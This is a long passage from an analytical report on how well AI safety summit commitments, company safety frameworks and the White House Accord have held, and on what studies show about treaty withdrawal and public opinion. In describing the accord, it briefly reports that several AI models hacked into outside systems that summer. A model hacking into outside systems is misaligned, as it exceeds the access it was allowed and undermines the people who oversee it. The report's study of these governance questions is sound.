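Governments have kept their promise to study the risks together. After Bletchley, a British minister listed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the summit's results in a statement to Parliament. At Seoul, states resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. An interim version came out that same month, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Supporting the report requires little of governments, and they do not have to act on its findings. Agreements to prevent accidents between navies have lasted partly for the same reason.

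The plan for shared risk thresholds lapsed. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended without any, though no government announced that it had given up on them. In September 2026, a group of leaders asked UN members to consider an institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed", which would first require agreement on the thresholds.

The promise to agree on a threshold was one of the few summit promises that might eventually have constrained a government, because doing nothing would be awkward once a model had crossed it. It may have failed for that reason, but the change of president in Washington and the French hosts' greater interest in investment are equally good explanations, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

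Shared testing standards have made slow progress. Governments said at Bletchley that they would develop them "in due course". They set no deadline, so they have not broken that promise, but three years later nine governments were still promising to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models".

The record on access for government testers is better but unclear. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release. It also cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. It is hard to say whether the companies ever broke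 the agreement, because the published Bletchley statement supports testing before release but does not name any models or set terms of access.

### The companies' safety frameworks

The easiest promise to check came from the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists American companies such as Amazon, Google and OpenAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China, whose government did not join the ministers' statement. Twenty companies had signed by February 2025, when the UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

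Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model came close to them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, quotes the strictest clause, which committed a company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

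When METR wrote that comparison in 2024, three developers had detailed policies of this kind: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve. Most of the signatories had therefore kept their promise, though some were late. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft by the deadline and a full version six months later.

Publishing a framework is easier than writing one that constrains the company. The 2025 assessment found that a company that copied the best practice of every other would score 54 per cent, three times the median, which was therefore about 18 per cent. It also found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

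Companies can also change the frameworks they wrote. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's updated comparison, notes that the policies allow changes as developers learn more about the risks. Some changes have weakened the promise to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while others continued.

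The companies made these revisions publicly, but neither presented them as leaving the Seoul commitments. The closest parallel is South Korea's handling of the "comfort women" agreement, which stayed formally in place after the government removed an important part of it. The companies' argument has some force, since a developer that stops may lose its position to a less careful one. But it applied equally in May 2024, when they signed a text that made no exception for what rivals did.

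A dispute over Google shows how hard it is to prove a breach. In March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent. Google, which had described the first release as experimental, replied that it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul text requires companies to be open about how they apply their safety frameworks but sets no deadline for publishing reports.

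Part of the Seoul promise has since become law in some places. A California statute that took effect in January 2026 required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that signed at Seoul and falls under such a law can no longer drop its framework at will, although it still decides most of the framework's contents.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

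President Trump obtained safety promises from six AI companies on 29 September 2026. He had earlier revoked Biden's order, and his government had rejected global rules. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed at Seoul, did not sign the accord. It is between a president and American companies, so no other government has a say in it.

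Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These also have to prevent models from hacking into outside systems, as several had done that summer.
- An internal team to check that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor to check them again.
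- An independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

The accord creates no legal duties. Its text says that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reads the accord as confirmation that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

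The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* give the same schedule.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
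| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most of the summit declarations, though none had passed as of early December 2026. Most require a company to set something up, not to show that it works. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public could learn that every company met its deadlines without learning what any auditor found.

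### The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security

Other governments meanwhile asked for more than the summits had produced. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, with colleagues from 18 other countries and the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. By the next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

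The demand for mandatory tests was stronger than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul declarations. But the leaders who made it were mostly asking others to act, and they did not include the leaders of the United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced developers. The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It contains three commitments.

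The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. Signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and gather them in a shared public collection, which could include testing methods.

The second concerns responsibility. Signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training.

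Under the third commitment, governments and companies would share information about serious incidents and build early warning systems. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees.

The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories of the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists only six governments but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan. She also reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

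CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the declaration as weak, and the text supports that criticism. The declaration requires developers to be able to shut a model down but does not specify a level of risk at which they must do so. The Seoul commitments went further in that respect, because they required companies to choose their own thresholds. The promise to comply strictly with national standards has effect only where authorities have set such standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are all based in the United States, whose government preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

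Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the declaration and the White House Accord. Google and Meta promised the American president outside audits but made no equivalent promise in Paris. The accord and the declaration overlap enough that a company could probably satisfy much of both with the same internal team and evaluators, so a refusal to sign the declaration may reflect politics more than safety practice.

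The United States and China also held direct talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment with no inspections, so outsiders cannot tell whether either military is observing it.

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as Swissinfo reported in *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). By then every date in the White House Accord will have passed. The Paris Declaration contains no dates, so its signatories will not have missed a deadline even if they have done nothing.

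## What statistical studies show about how long agreements last

The AI summit commitments are at most three years old, so they cannot yet show how long such promises usually last. Several researchers have counted the outcomes of hundreds or thousands of older agreements, including many that never made the news.

### How often governments leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. The rate has not risen in recent years. It may seem to have risen because many news reports are about threats to leave, and governments carry out only about one threat in ten. In 2018, for instance, President Trump threatened to take the United States out of NATO. Other members sped up their plans to spend more on defence, and the United States stayed.

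About half of the governments that leave an organisation later rejoin it. The United States left UNESCO in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

The count probably misses some exits, because the two researchers found most of their cases by searching news reports, and a country's exit from an obscure organisation may not be reported. If so, obscure organisations look somewhat more durable in these data than they are.

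### Which governments leave

A government is more likely to withdraw from an international organisation when its preferred policies have moved away from those of the other members. It is also more likely to withdraw when its power is declining, since it can expect to have even less influence over the organisation later. Both findings fit von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's view that withdrawal is usually a last attempt to bargain for change. The first finding concerns governments' preferences, which voters may not share or even know about.

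Most withdrawals involve one country with a particular grievance, but when a powerful member leaves, others may follow. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries did so within five years, including France, Belgium and New Zealand, though very few voters are likely to have asked for these withdrawals.

The same research found no systematic link between having a populist or nationalist government and withdrawing. Many such governments criticise international organisations but never leave one. De Vries and colleagues put more weight on popular opposition, which they believe has delayed new institutions and led to some withdrawals. Both can be right, because popular opposition could cause a few famous exits, such as Britain's from the European Union, without making populist governments more likely to leave on average.

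Diverging preferences also predict far more exits than occur. Weyrauch (2021), in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, argues that governments often stay because they expect opposition at home. In a coalition government, for example, a party that values the organisation may be able to veto an exit. But coalition partners can also share the blame for an unpopular exit, which might make them more willing to leave. This argument extends Putnam's two-level game from joining an agreement to leaving one, though the opposition in it comes mainly from other politicians.

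### Treaties without an organisation

These figures cover only organisations with at least three member states and a secretariat. They therefore omit most of the agreements people cite as evidence that elite deals are easily undone, including SALT II, the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement.

Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted exits from multilateral treaties in the UN's records for 1945 to 2010. Governments deposited 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties in that period, and on 572 occasions one country left while others remained bound. That is about one exit for every 130 ratifications. Bang-Jensen, in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, identified more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. The longer period probably cannot account for such a large difference, so estimates of how often countries leave treaties depend heavily on what researchers count.

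| Study | What counts as an ending | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | A country withdraws from a formal organisation | 1914–2022 | 387 |
| Schmidt | A country leaves a multilateral treaty that still binds others | 1945–2010 | 572 |
| Bang-Jensen | A country withdraws from a treaty in the UN archive | 1919–2019 | Over 4,800 |
| Nyarko | An agreement drops off the official US list | Signed 1982–2012 | About 1,600 |

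The countries most prone to leaving treaties are often among the most committed to international cooperation. Bang-Jensen cites Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which rank high for exits even after accounting for how many treaties they have joined. Some of their exits were from treaties that had come to look wrong, such as early twentieth-century labour conventions that barred women from certain work to protect them. Countries with strong women's rights were more likely to leave these conventions than countries where those rights were weak.

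Bang-Jensen also found that countries more often leave treaties that are precise or that give authority to an outside body. This fits the record of military agreements between Russia and the West but not von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's results for organisations, so the evidence on demanding agreements is mixed.

### Treaties compared with executive agreements

Nyarko found that Article II treaties last longer than executive agreements. The study covered 7,966 US agreements, of which only about 5 per cent were treaties. About a fifth of the agreements had ended by the close of the study.

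The agreements that had ended lasted 7.3 years on average. That is not the average lifetime of all agreements, because it leaves out the other four fifths, which were still going. Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, accounts for the ongoing agreements by estimating the risk of ending in each year among the agreements that have lasted that long.

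Suppose a researcher follows 100 agreements and 5 end in their first year. Another 15 are so new that the study finishes before their second year begins. Of the remaining 80, 4 end in their second year. The risk is 5 per cent in each year, so the estimated chance of lasting two years is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. The 15 newest agreements count towards the first year's estimate and are then left out, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how long they lasted.

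Nyarko's main model, the Cox proportional hazards model, also adjusts for differences between agreements. In simplified form it is

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

where h₀(t) is the baseline risk of ending at age t, x is a characteristic such as being a treaty, and β measures its effect. A negative β means a lower risk. The coefficient for treaties was negative in every version of the model, including versions that allowed for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's strength in the Senate.

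Nyarko illustrates the result with a typical example, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. The working paper puts the chance that it would end within the study period at 50 per cent for an executive agreement and 15 per cent for a treaty. These numbers appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk at each moment and so are higher than the actual probability. Converting them to probabilities gives about 40 per cent for the executive agreement (1 − e^(−0.5)) and 14 per cent for the treaty, which match another pair of estimates in the paper. On either reading, the treaty was much more likely to last.

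One explanation for why treaties last longer than executive agreements is that they are harder to get through the Senate, so only a president who means to keep the promise will seek one, and other governments can read that choice as a sign of commitment. If so, the gap between the two should be widest when the president has little support in the Senate. It was slightly wider then. A treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27 per cent of an executive agreement's when the president's support was low, and about 31 per cent when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary, since no president in the period could pass a treaty without votes from the other party.

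### Agreements that were meant to end

Koremenos (2019) objects in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Nyarko's model leaves out how long each agreement was supposed to last. Governments design many agreements to expire, and executive agreements are much more likely than treaties to have an end date. The United States, for example, made four agreements with Taiwan in about a decade to supply surplus farm goods, each replacing the last with new quantities and terms. Nyarko's method would count every replacement as the end of an agreement, although the cooperation continued.

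An end date can even make cooperation possible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 raised prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent division would have been very hard to agree on, so governments accepted a temporary one and renegotiated it in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent between the first agreement and the last. Koremenos compares such agreements to treatment for a broken leg, which ends because it has worked.

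Swaine notes in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the official list does not record why an agreement ended. Either the United States or its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Some agreements, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts", also stay on the list after everyone has stopped using them. Nyarko defends counting planned expiry as a sign of unreliability, arguing that governments may choose a short term because they doubt each other. That must sometimes be true, but distrust is an unlikely reason for a short agreement on surplus cotton.

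Treaties may also last longer because of what they are about. Senators sometimes insist on the treaty form for agreements they consider important, as they did with SALT II, and such agreements may be designed to last whatever their form. The list also includes only agreements that came into force, which excludes treaties that failed in the Senate. The treaties in the comparison have therefore already passed a Senate vote that most executive agreements never face.

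Given these objections, the gap between 40 and 14 per cent can't be used to work out how much longer a particular executive agreement would have lasted as a treaty, though the Senate's consent may still help agreements last. To find out, a researcher would have to compare only the agreements that one side abandoned, leaving out planned expiries and replacements. Even then, the result would concern support among senators, which can differ greatly from support among the public.

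### What leaving costs abroad

A country that leaves a treaty loses some cooperation with the remaining members. Schmidt compared how often remaining members and nonmembers ratified agreements with the departing country before and after its exit. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the nonmembers to estimate what would have happened without the exit. For example, if ratifications by nonmembers rose from 100 to 110 while those by remaining members rose from 100 to only 101, the estimated effect of the exit would be nine fewer ratifications by remaining members.

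In the seven years after a country left an agreement, its fellow members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it. The number ratified by non-members did not change significantly. Schmidt also found that the drop among members was not due to the departing country losing interest in new agreements. The difference suggests that governments react more to being let down themselves than to a country's general reputation. This distinction hardly matters for the Paris Agreement, because nearly every government is a member.

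The penalty for leaving a treaty was larger when the exit got more public attention. It also spread further into other fields when the treaty concerned security or trade, where one country's exit directly harms the other members. After exits from human rights or environmental treaties, the damage mostly stayed within the same field. A president who leaves a climate agreement may therefore lose little in trade talks, though one who leaves publicly will probably lose more than one who leaves quietly.

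A loss of 8 per cent is modest, and a government could easily decide that it was worth accepting. The figure is also an average over many countries, and the data end in 2010, before the best-known American withdrawals. The data exclude informal agreements, so they cannot show whether dropping a political commitment leads to a similar loss.

An agreement usually survives the withdrawal of a member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals in general do not cause an organisation to collapse, although the loss of a founding member can hasten its end. The exit of an economically powerful country seems to help an organisation survive, often because the remaining members reform it or the country returns. Similarly, after the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the other eleven countries kept most of the agreement.

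### Whether promising to leave wins votes

Even if leaving hurts a country abroad, politicians might do it to gain support at home. In *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tested this shortly before the November 2020 US election. They first asked Americans whether the United States should stay in or leave international organisations that sometimes fall short, and 65 per cent preferred to stay.

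The researchers then showed 1,824 people pairs of invented presidential candidates and asked which they would vote for. They randomly varied each candidate's sex, race, experience and position on leaving an imperfect organisation. They also varied party in one version of the experiment, and home region and domestic policies in the other. Because these characteristics varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much the promise to leave mattered by itself.

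| Voters | Effect of promising to leave, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Republicans | About 5 more likely to choose the candidate |
| Independents | 4 to 5 less likely |
| Democrats | 6 to 10 less likely |

Across all voters, the effect of promising to leave was close to zero in the version that named the candidates' party and negative in the other. The Republican gain is less certain than the Democratic loss, since it lost statistical significance in one check that allowed for inattentive respondents. A promise to leave therefore looks more useful in a Republican primary than in a general election.

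Real withdrawals have divided Americans along similar lines. Fletcher Forum's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* cites a poll on the treaty that banned medium-range nuclear missiles. Seventy-three per cent of Republicans supported leaving the treaty, and 74 per cent of Democrats opposed leaving.

In a second experiment, people read a speech by an imaginary candidate who boasted of having left NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Those who also read that these bodies did not advance American interests were about 6 per cent more likely to support the candidate. But another group read only that the organisations' headquarters needed to move, and this raised support almost as much. Voters may simply have preferred a candidate who gave a reason.

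Both experiments probably exaggerate the effect on a real election, because the researchers told people about a candidate's position that they might otherwise never have heard of. Like the trade votes that Guisinger studied, a promise to leave can win or lose support only among people who notice it.

### Whether public opinion predicts durability

None of these studies measures what the public thought of the agreements it counts, and it is not clear that anyone has done so for a large sample. The statistics therefore cannot show whether popular agreements last longer than unpopular ones.

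Indirect evidence suggests that the link between public support and how long agreements last is weak. Bang-Jensen comes closest to measuring public opinion, using European surveys from 1999 to 2019 that asked people how much they trusted their political institutions. Countries with high trust were less likely to leave a treaty to escape the consequences of breaking it, but more likely to leave one because they rejected its principles. However, trust in political institutions is very different from support for a particular treaty.

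In the United States, Republican voters are now much keener than Democratic voters on leaving international organisations, so if voters drive withdrawals, Republican presidents should leave more of them. Yet von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count seven withdrawals from formal organisations under Democratic administrations between 1945 and 2022, and six under Republican ones. This is only a rough test, because the parties' voters were less divided on the subject for much of that period and the count omits the Paris Agreement, the Iran deal and all withdrawals since January 2025.

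A proper test would start with a sample of agreements that researchers chose without knowing how they ended. Each agreement would need a poll from about the time of signing, with the same wording every time, since support for the Iran deal varied by as much as 30 points depending on the question. The poll would also have to ask whether people had heard of the agreement and whether it affected their vote. Researchers would then need to record whether governments complied with each agreement and how it ended, separating abandonment from planned expiry.

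Hardly any polls measure public support for ordinary agreements, because pollsters ask about the ones already in political trouble. A study would also need a large sample. Suppose researchers polled on 200 agreements, and governments later abandoned 25 of the 100 least popular and 15 of the 100 most popular. Even if popularity had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in thirteen.

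Even with good polls, it would be hard to tell cause from effect. A leader who intends to leave an agreement usually attacks it first, and Arias argues in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* that such statements mainly cue the leader's own supporters. Falling support would then predict the exit without having caused it. Opinion and durability may also share a cause, since an agreement that works badly tends to lose both public support and members. And negotiators who expect public anger may weaken an agreement until it is easy to keep, or never sign it, which would make the unpopular agreements in the sample seem misleadingly durable.

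Polling before the signing would reduce the first problem but not the other two. A better approach might be to follow one agreement in many countries at once. Because the text would be the same everywhere, its content could not explain why some members left and others stayed. Researchers could then see whether the countries where the public disliked the agreement most left first. They would still have to work out whether those publics had made up their own minds or followed their politicians.

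## Whether voters follow politicians on foreign commitments

Most people will give a pollster an opinion on a treaty they have never read, and many seem to adopt the opinion of a politician they trust. Political scientists call this following an elite cue, a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that people use to decide what they think. If most opinions on agreements form this way, a poll taken just before a withdrawal mainly reflects what politicians have been saying, and low support is weak evidence that voters wanted to leave.

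### How opinions spread from politicians

The standard theory comes from the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people rarely have fixed views on specific issues. When asked for an opinion, they put together an answer from whatever ideas come to mind first. Many of those ideas come from politicians through the news. But people differ greatly in how much political news they take in, and only those who know something about politics are likely to notice that a message conflicts with their values and reject it.

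The theory predicts that support for an international agreement will rise broadly when the leaders of both parties back it. When the parties disagree, voters should split along party lines, and the gap should be widest among those who follow politics most closely, because people who don't follow politics hear little from either side.

The chance that a message persuades someone is the chance that they hear it multiplied by the chance that they accept it if they do. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a president campaigning for a treaty.

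| How closely people follow politics | Hear the message | President's supporters: accept it if they hear it | President's supporters: persuaded | Opponents: accept it if they hear it | Opponents: persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely | 90% | 90% | 81% | 20% | 18% |
| A little | 50% | 90% | 45% | 60% | 30% |
| Hardly at all | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% | 9% |

The president most easily persuades supporters who follow politics closely and opponents who follow it a little. These opponents are easier to persuade than others because they often hear the message but don't know enough to reject it.

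Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the Vietnam War, while highly informed liberals turned against it as an antiwar message emerged. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, argues that their opinions depended on the messages they were hearing. It is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions if liberals had been thinking the war through for themselves.

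The federal budget deficit is a simpler example. In December 2007, when George W. Bush was president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit a very important problem. Four years later, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to say so. In both years the gap was widest among well-informed people.

Page, Shapiro and Dempsey found in *What Moves Public Opinion?* that popular presidents tended to move opinion towards their own position and unpopular ones did not. They also found that news commentators and experts had strong effects. An unpopular president may therefore need other people to make the case for an agreement.

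### When experts can persuade both parties

Guisinger and Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, tested when experts can sway public opinion. They ran nine experiments in a 2012 national survey of about 2,000 Americans. The topics included the World Trade Organization, the International Criminal Court, China's currency, a possible airstrike on Iran's nuclear programme, and cap-and-trade, a system for limiting greenhouse gas emissions.

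For each issue, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. A control group read only a short description of the issue. The other three groups also read the same recommendation from many experts, whom the text described as Democratic, as Republican or without naming a party. The table shows the share of the control group that already agreed with the experts, and how many percentage points higher or lower agreement was in the other groups.

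| Expert view | Voters | Control group | Experts, no party | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the WTO's dispute system more | Democrats | 19% | +16 | +20 | +4 |
| Use the WTO's dispute system more | Republicans | 13% | +23 | +23 | +34 |
| Don't retaliate over China's currency | Democrats | 13% | +23 | +16 | +12 |
| Don't retaliate over China's currency | Republicans | 8% | +16 | +18 | +20 |
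| Adopt cap-and-trade | Democrats | 58% | +1 | 0 | −11 |
| Adopt cap-and-trade | Republicans | 18% | 0 | 0 | +11 |
| Don't bomb Iran's nuclear sites | Democrats | 60% | +3 | +2 | +7 |
| Don't bomb Iran's nuclear sites | Republicans | 22% | +5 | +3 | +6 |

Differences of seven points or less in this table could easily be chance.

Voters of both parties started with similar views on the WTO and China's currency, and few agreed with the experts. On the WTO, 69 per cent of the control group had no opinion. Almost any expert could persuade voters of both parties on these two issues. The results for the International Criminal Court were similar, and agreement with the experts rose by as much as 27 points.

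Republicans and Democrats were already 40 points apart on cap-and-trade, and experts with no stated party had no effect. A Republican endorsement won over some Republicans but put off just as many Democrats, even though most Democrats favoured the policy. Guisinger and Saunders call this backlash "somewhat curious". On Iran, a Republican endorsement made Republicans 14 points less likely to reject the experts' view, but more than half of that shift was to "don't know".

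Syria was an exception. Democrats and Republicans barely differed over military intervention there, yet expert advice in favour of it had little effect on public opinion in 2012, and almost none when the researchers repeated the question during the chemical weapons crisis of August 2013. Weariness after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had probably hardened views in both parties.

A real campaign would probably have smaller effects, since people in these experiments read one message, saw no reply from the other side, and answered right away. Even so, the results suggest that an agreement's supporters should make their case before the parties divide over it. Guisinger and Saunders add that anyone who wants to stop an expert view from spreading should try to make the issue partisan. Climate policy had been partisan for years by 2017, so the experts who defended the Paris Agreement that year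 probably changed few minds.

### Signals from other voters

Voters may also follow one another. Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, found that signals from ordinary people influenced opinion at least as much as signals from politicians.

Kertzer and Zeitzoff begin with a case that elite cue theory explains badly. In July 2014 Israel attacked Gaza in response to rocket fire from Hamas. Politicians of both American parties firmly supported Israel, and the Senate unanimously blamed Hamas. In a Pew poll they cite from that month, 60 per cent of Republicans also blamed Hamas. Democrats were divided even though their leaders were not, with 29 per cent blaming Hamas and 26 per cent blaming Israel.

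The researchers then ran five experiments on about 4,500 American adults between 2014 and 2016. According to the Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, participants read an invented newspaper article, presented as real, about a debate in Washington, such as whether to send more American forces to Asia. The researchers randomly varied which politicians supported the policy and whether other participants mostly supported or opposed it.

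Other participants' views consistently influenced people's opinions. One experiment asked about complying with the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, a body that few Americans have heard of. Support for compliance rose when people read that others favoured it and fell when they read that others opposed it. The influence of politicians varied greatly from issue to issue, and was weaker among Trump voters and people who distrusted the government. People's existing views on military force and America's role in the world mattered more than the views of either politicians or other participants.

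Guisinger and Saunders also found that the effect of politicians' signals depends on the issue, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Outside an experiment, it is also hard to tell where ordinary people's views come from, because a voter's friends may be repeating something a politician said. More worryingly for agreements, if people move towards what they take to be the majority view, a false belief that an agreement is unpopular could make it unpopular.

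### The Paris Agreement before and after the 2025 order

In early January 2025, just before President Trump's second inauguration, Arias and her co-author Lotem Bassan-Nygate showed Americans expert projections about whether the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Some people read that the country would probably leave, some that it would probably stay, and some that the outcome was uncertain. Those who read that it would probably leave expressed less support for the agreement than the others did, especially if they were Republicans.

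The researchers varied only a forecast and gave no one a new argument against the agreement, so the expectation of leaving seems to have lowered support by itself. Some Republicans may have taken the forecast as a reminder of what Trump wanted. Others may have seen no point in supporting an agreement their country was about to abandon.

Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January. The researchers interviewed some of the same people again between 23 January and 27 February, and found Republican support 9.3 percentage points lower than before. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the news was available to everyone, which left no comparison group, and because Trump said and did many other things in those weeks that could have affected support.

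The fall was about half the size of the one in the Chicago Council's polls after Trump's first withdrawal announcement. Those polls asked a different question of different people each time. Republicans had also known Trump's view of the agreement for years by 2025, which may have left fewer of them to persuade.

Americans' beliefs about climate change hardly changed in the January experiment, so Republicans who turned against the agreement had probably not reconsidered the science. This makes it more likely that they were following Trump. The forecast of withdrawal also made Republicans less supportive of international law in general, but the order itself did not reduce that support further.

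In Argentina, the researchers told one group about a possible Argentine withdrawal and another about the American exit, and gave a third only background on the agreement. The prospect of their own country leaving made Argentines less supportive of the agreement and slightly less concerned about climate change, an issue that divides them less than it does Americans. It also reduced their support for international law and some other agreements, mainly on human rights and security.

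News of the American exit from the Paris Agreement did not meaningfully change Argentine support for it. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer found something similar when they surveyed about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States for *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*. Respondents in both countries cared how much other countries contributed, but the researchers concluded that other countries' failure to meet their commitments would probably not turn respondents against the agreement. Voters seem to respond more to their own leaders than to what other governments do.

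### What politicians think voters want

Politicians who want to please the public have to guess what it wants, and may guess wrong. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of American surveys from 2004 to 2024. One survey in each pair asked members of the public for their views on foreign policy. The other asked foreign policy elites, such as officials, members of Congress, academics and journalists, to estimate what share of the public held those views. The surveys included 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public.

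The elites' average estimate of public opinion was close to the truth on only one of 24 questions. They consistently thought the public more isolationist than it was. On average, 80 per cent of them underestimated support for policies of international engagement, and 93 per cent overestimated support for turning inward. In 2018 and 2020, at least 95 per cent underestimated how many Americans thought trade was good for the economy. On another question, 91 per cent overestimated how many wanted to reduce the country's commitment to NATO.

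Politicians often assume that voters agree with them on domestic policy, but on foreign policy even elites who favoured engagement underestimated how many voters shared their view. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to a stereotype of an inward-looking public. In a 2018 experiment about a hypothetical military intervention, elites underestimated public support by about 15 percentage points more than ordinary people did, so the difficulty of guessing other people's opinions does not fully explain the error.

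Politicians could therefore abandon an agreement because they wrongly believe that voters oppose it. Suppose 60 per cent of voters favour an agreement, but most legislators believe that only 40 per cent do. A president attacks it, expecting to gain votes. Legislators who support it say nothing, because they think defending it would lose them votes. Voters hear only one side, and the president's supporters begin to agree with the president. A later poll then seems to confirm the legislators' mistaken belief.

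The study did not trace any withdrawal to such a mistake, and the Paris Agreement is a doubtful example. When Trump announced the first exit, he said he was "elected to represent the citizens of Pittsburgh, not Paris". Friedhoff and Goldsmith, in *Despite US Withdrawal from Paris Agreement, Majority Still Supports It*, found that the decision was at odds with the views of the public as a whole. But most Republicans favoured it, so Trump was not misreading his own voters. Misperception may better explain why an agreement's supporters fail to defend it. For instance, it might have discouraged President Biden from trying to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, although union opposition explains that at least as well.

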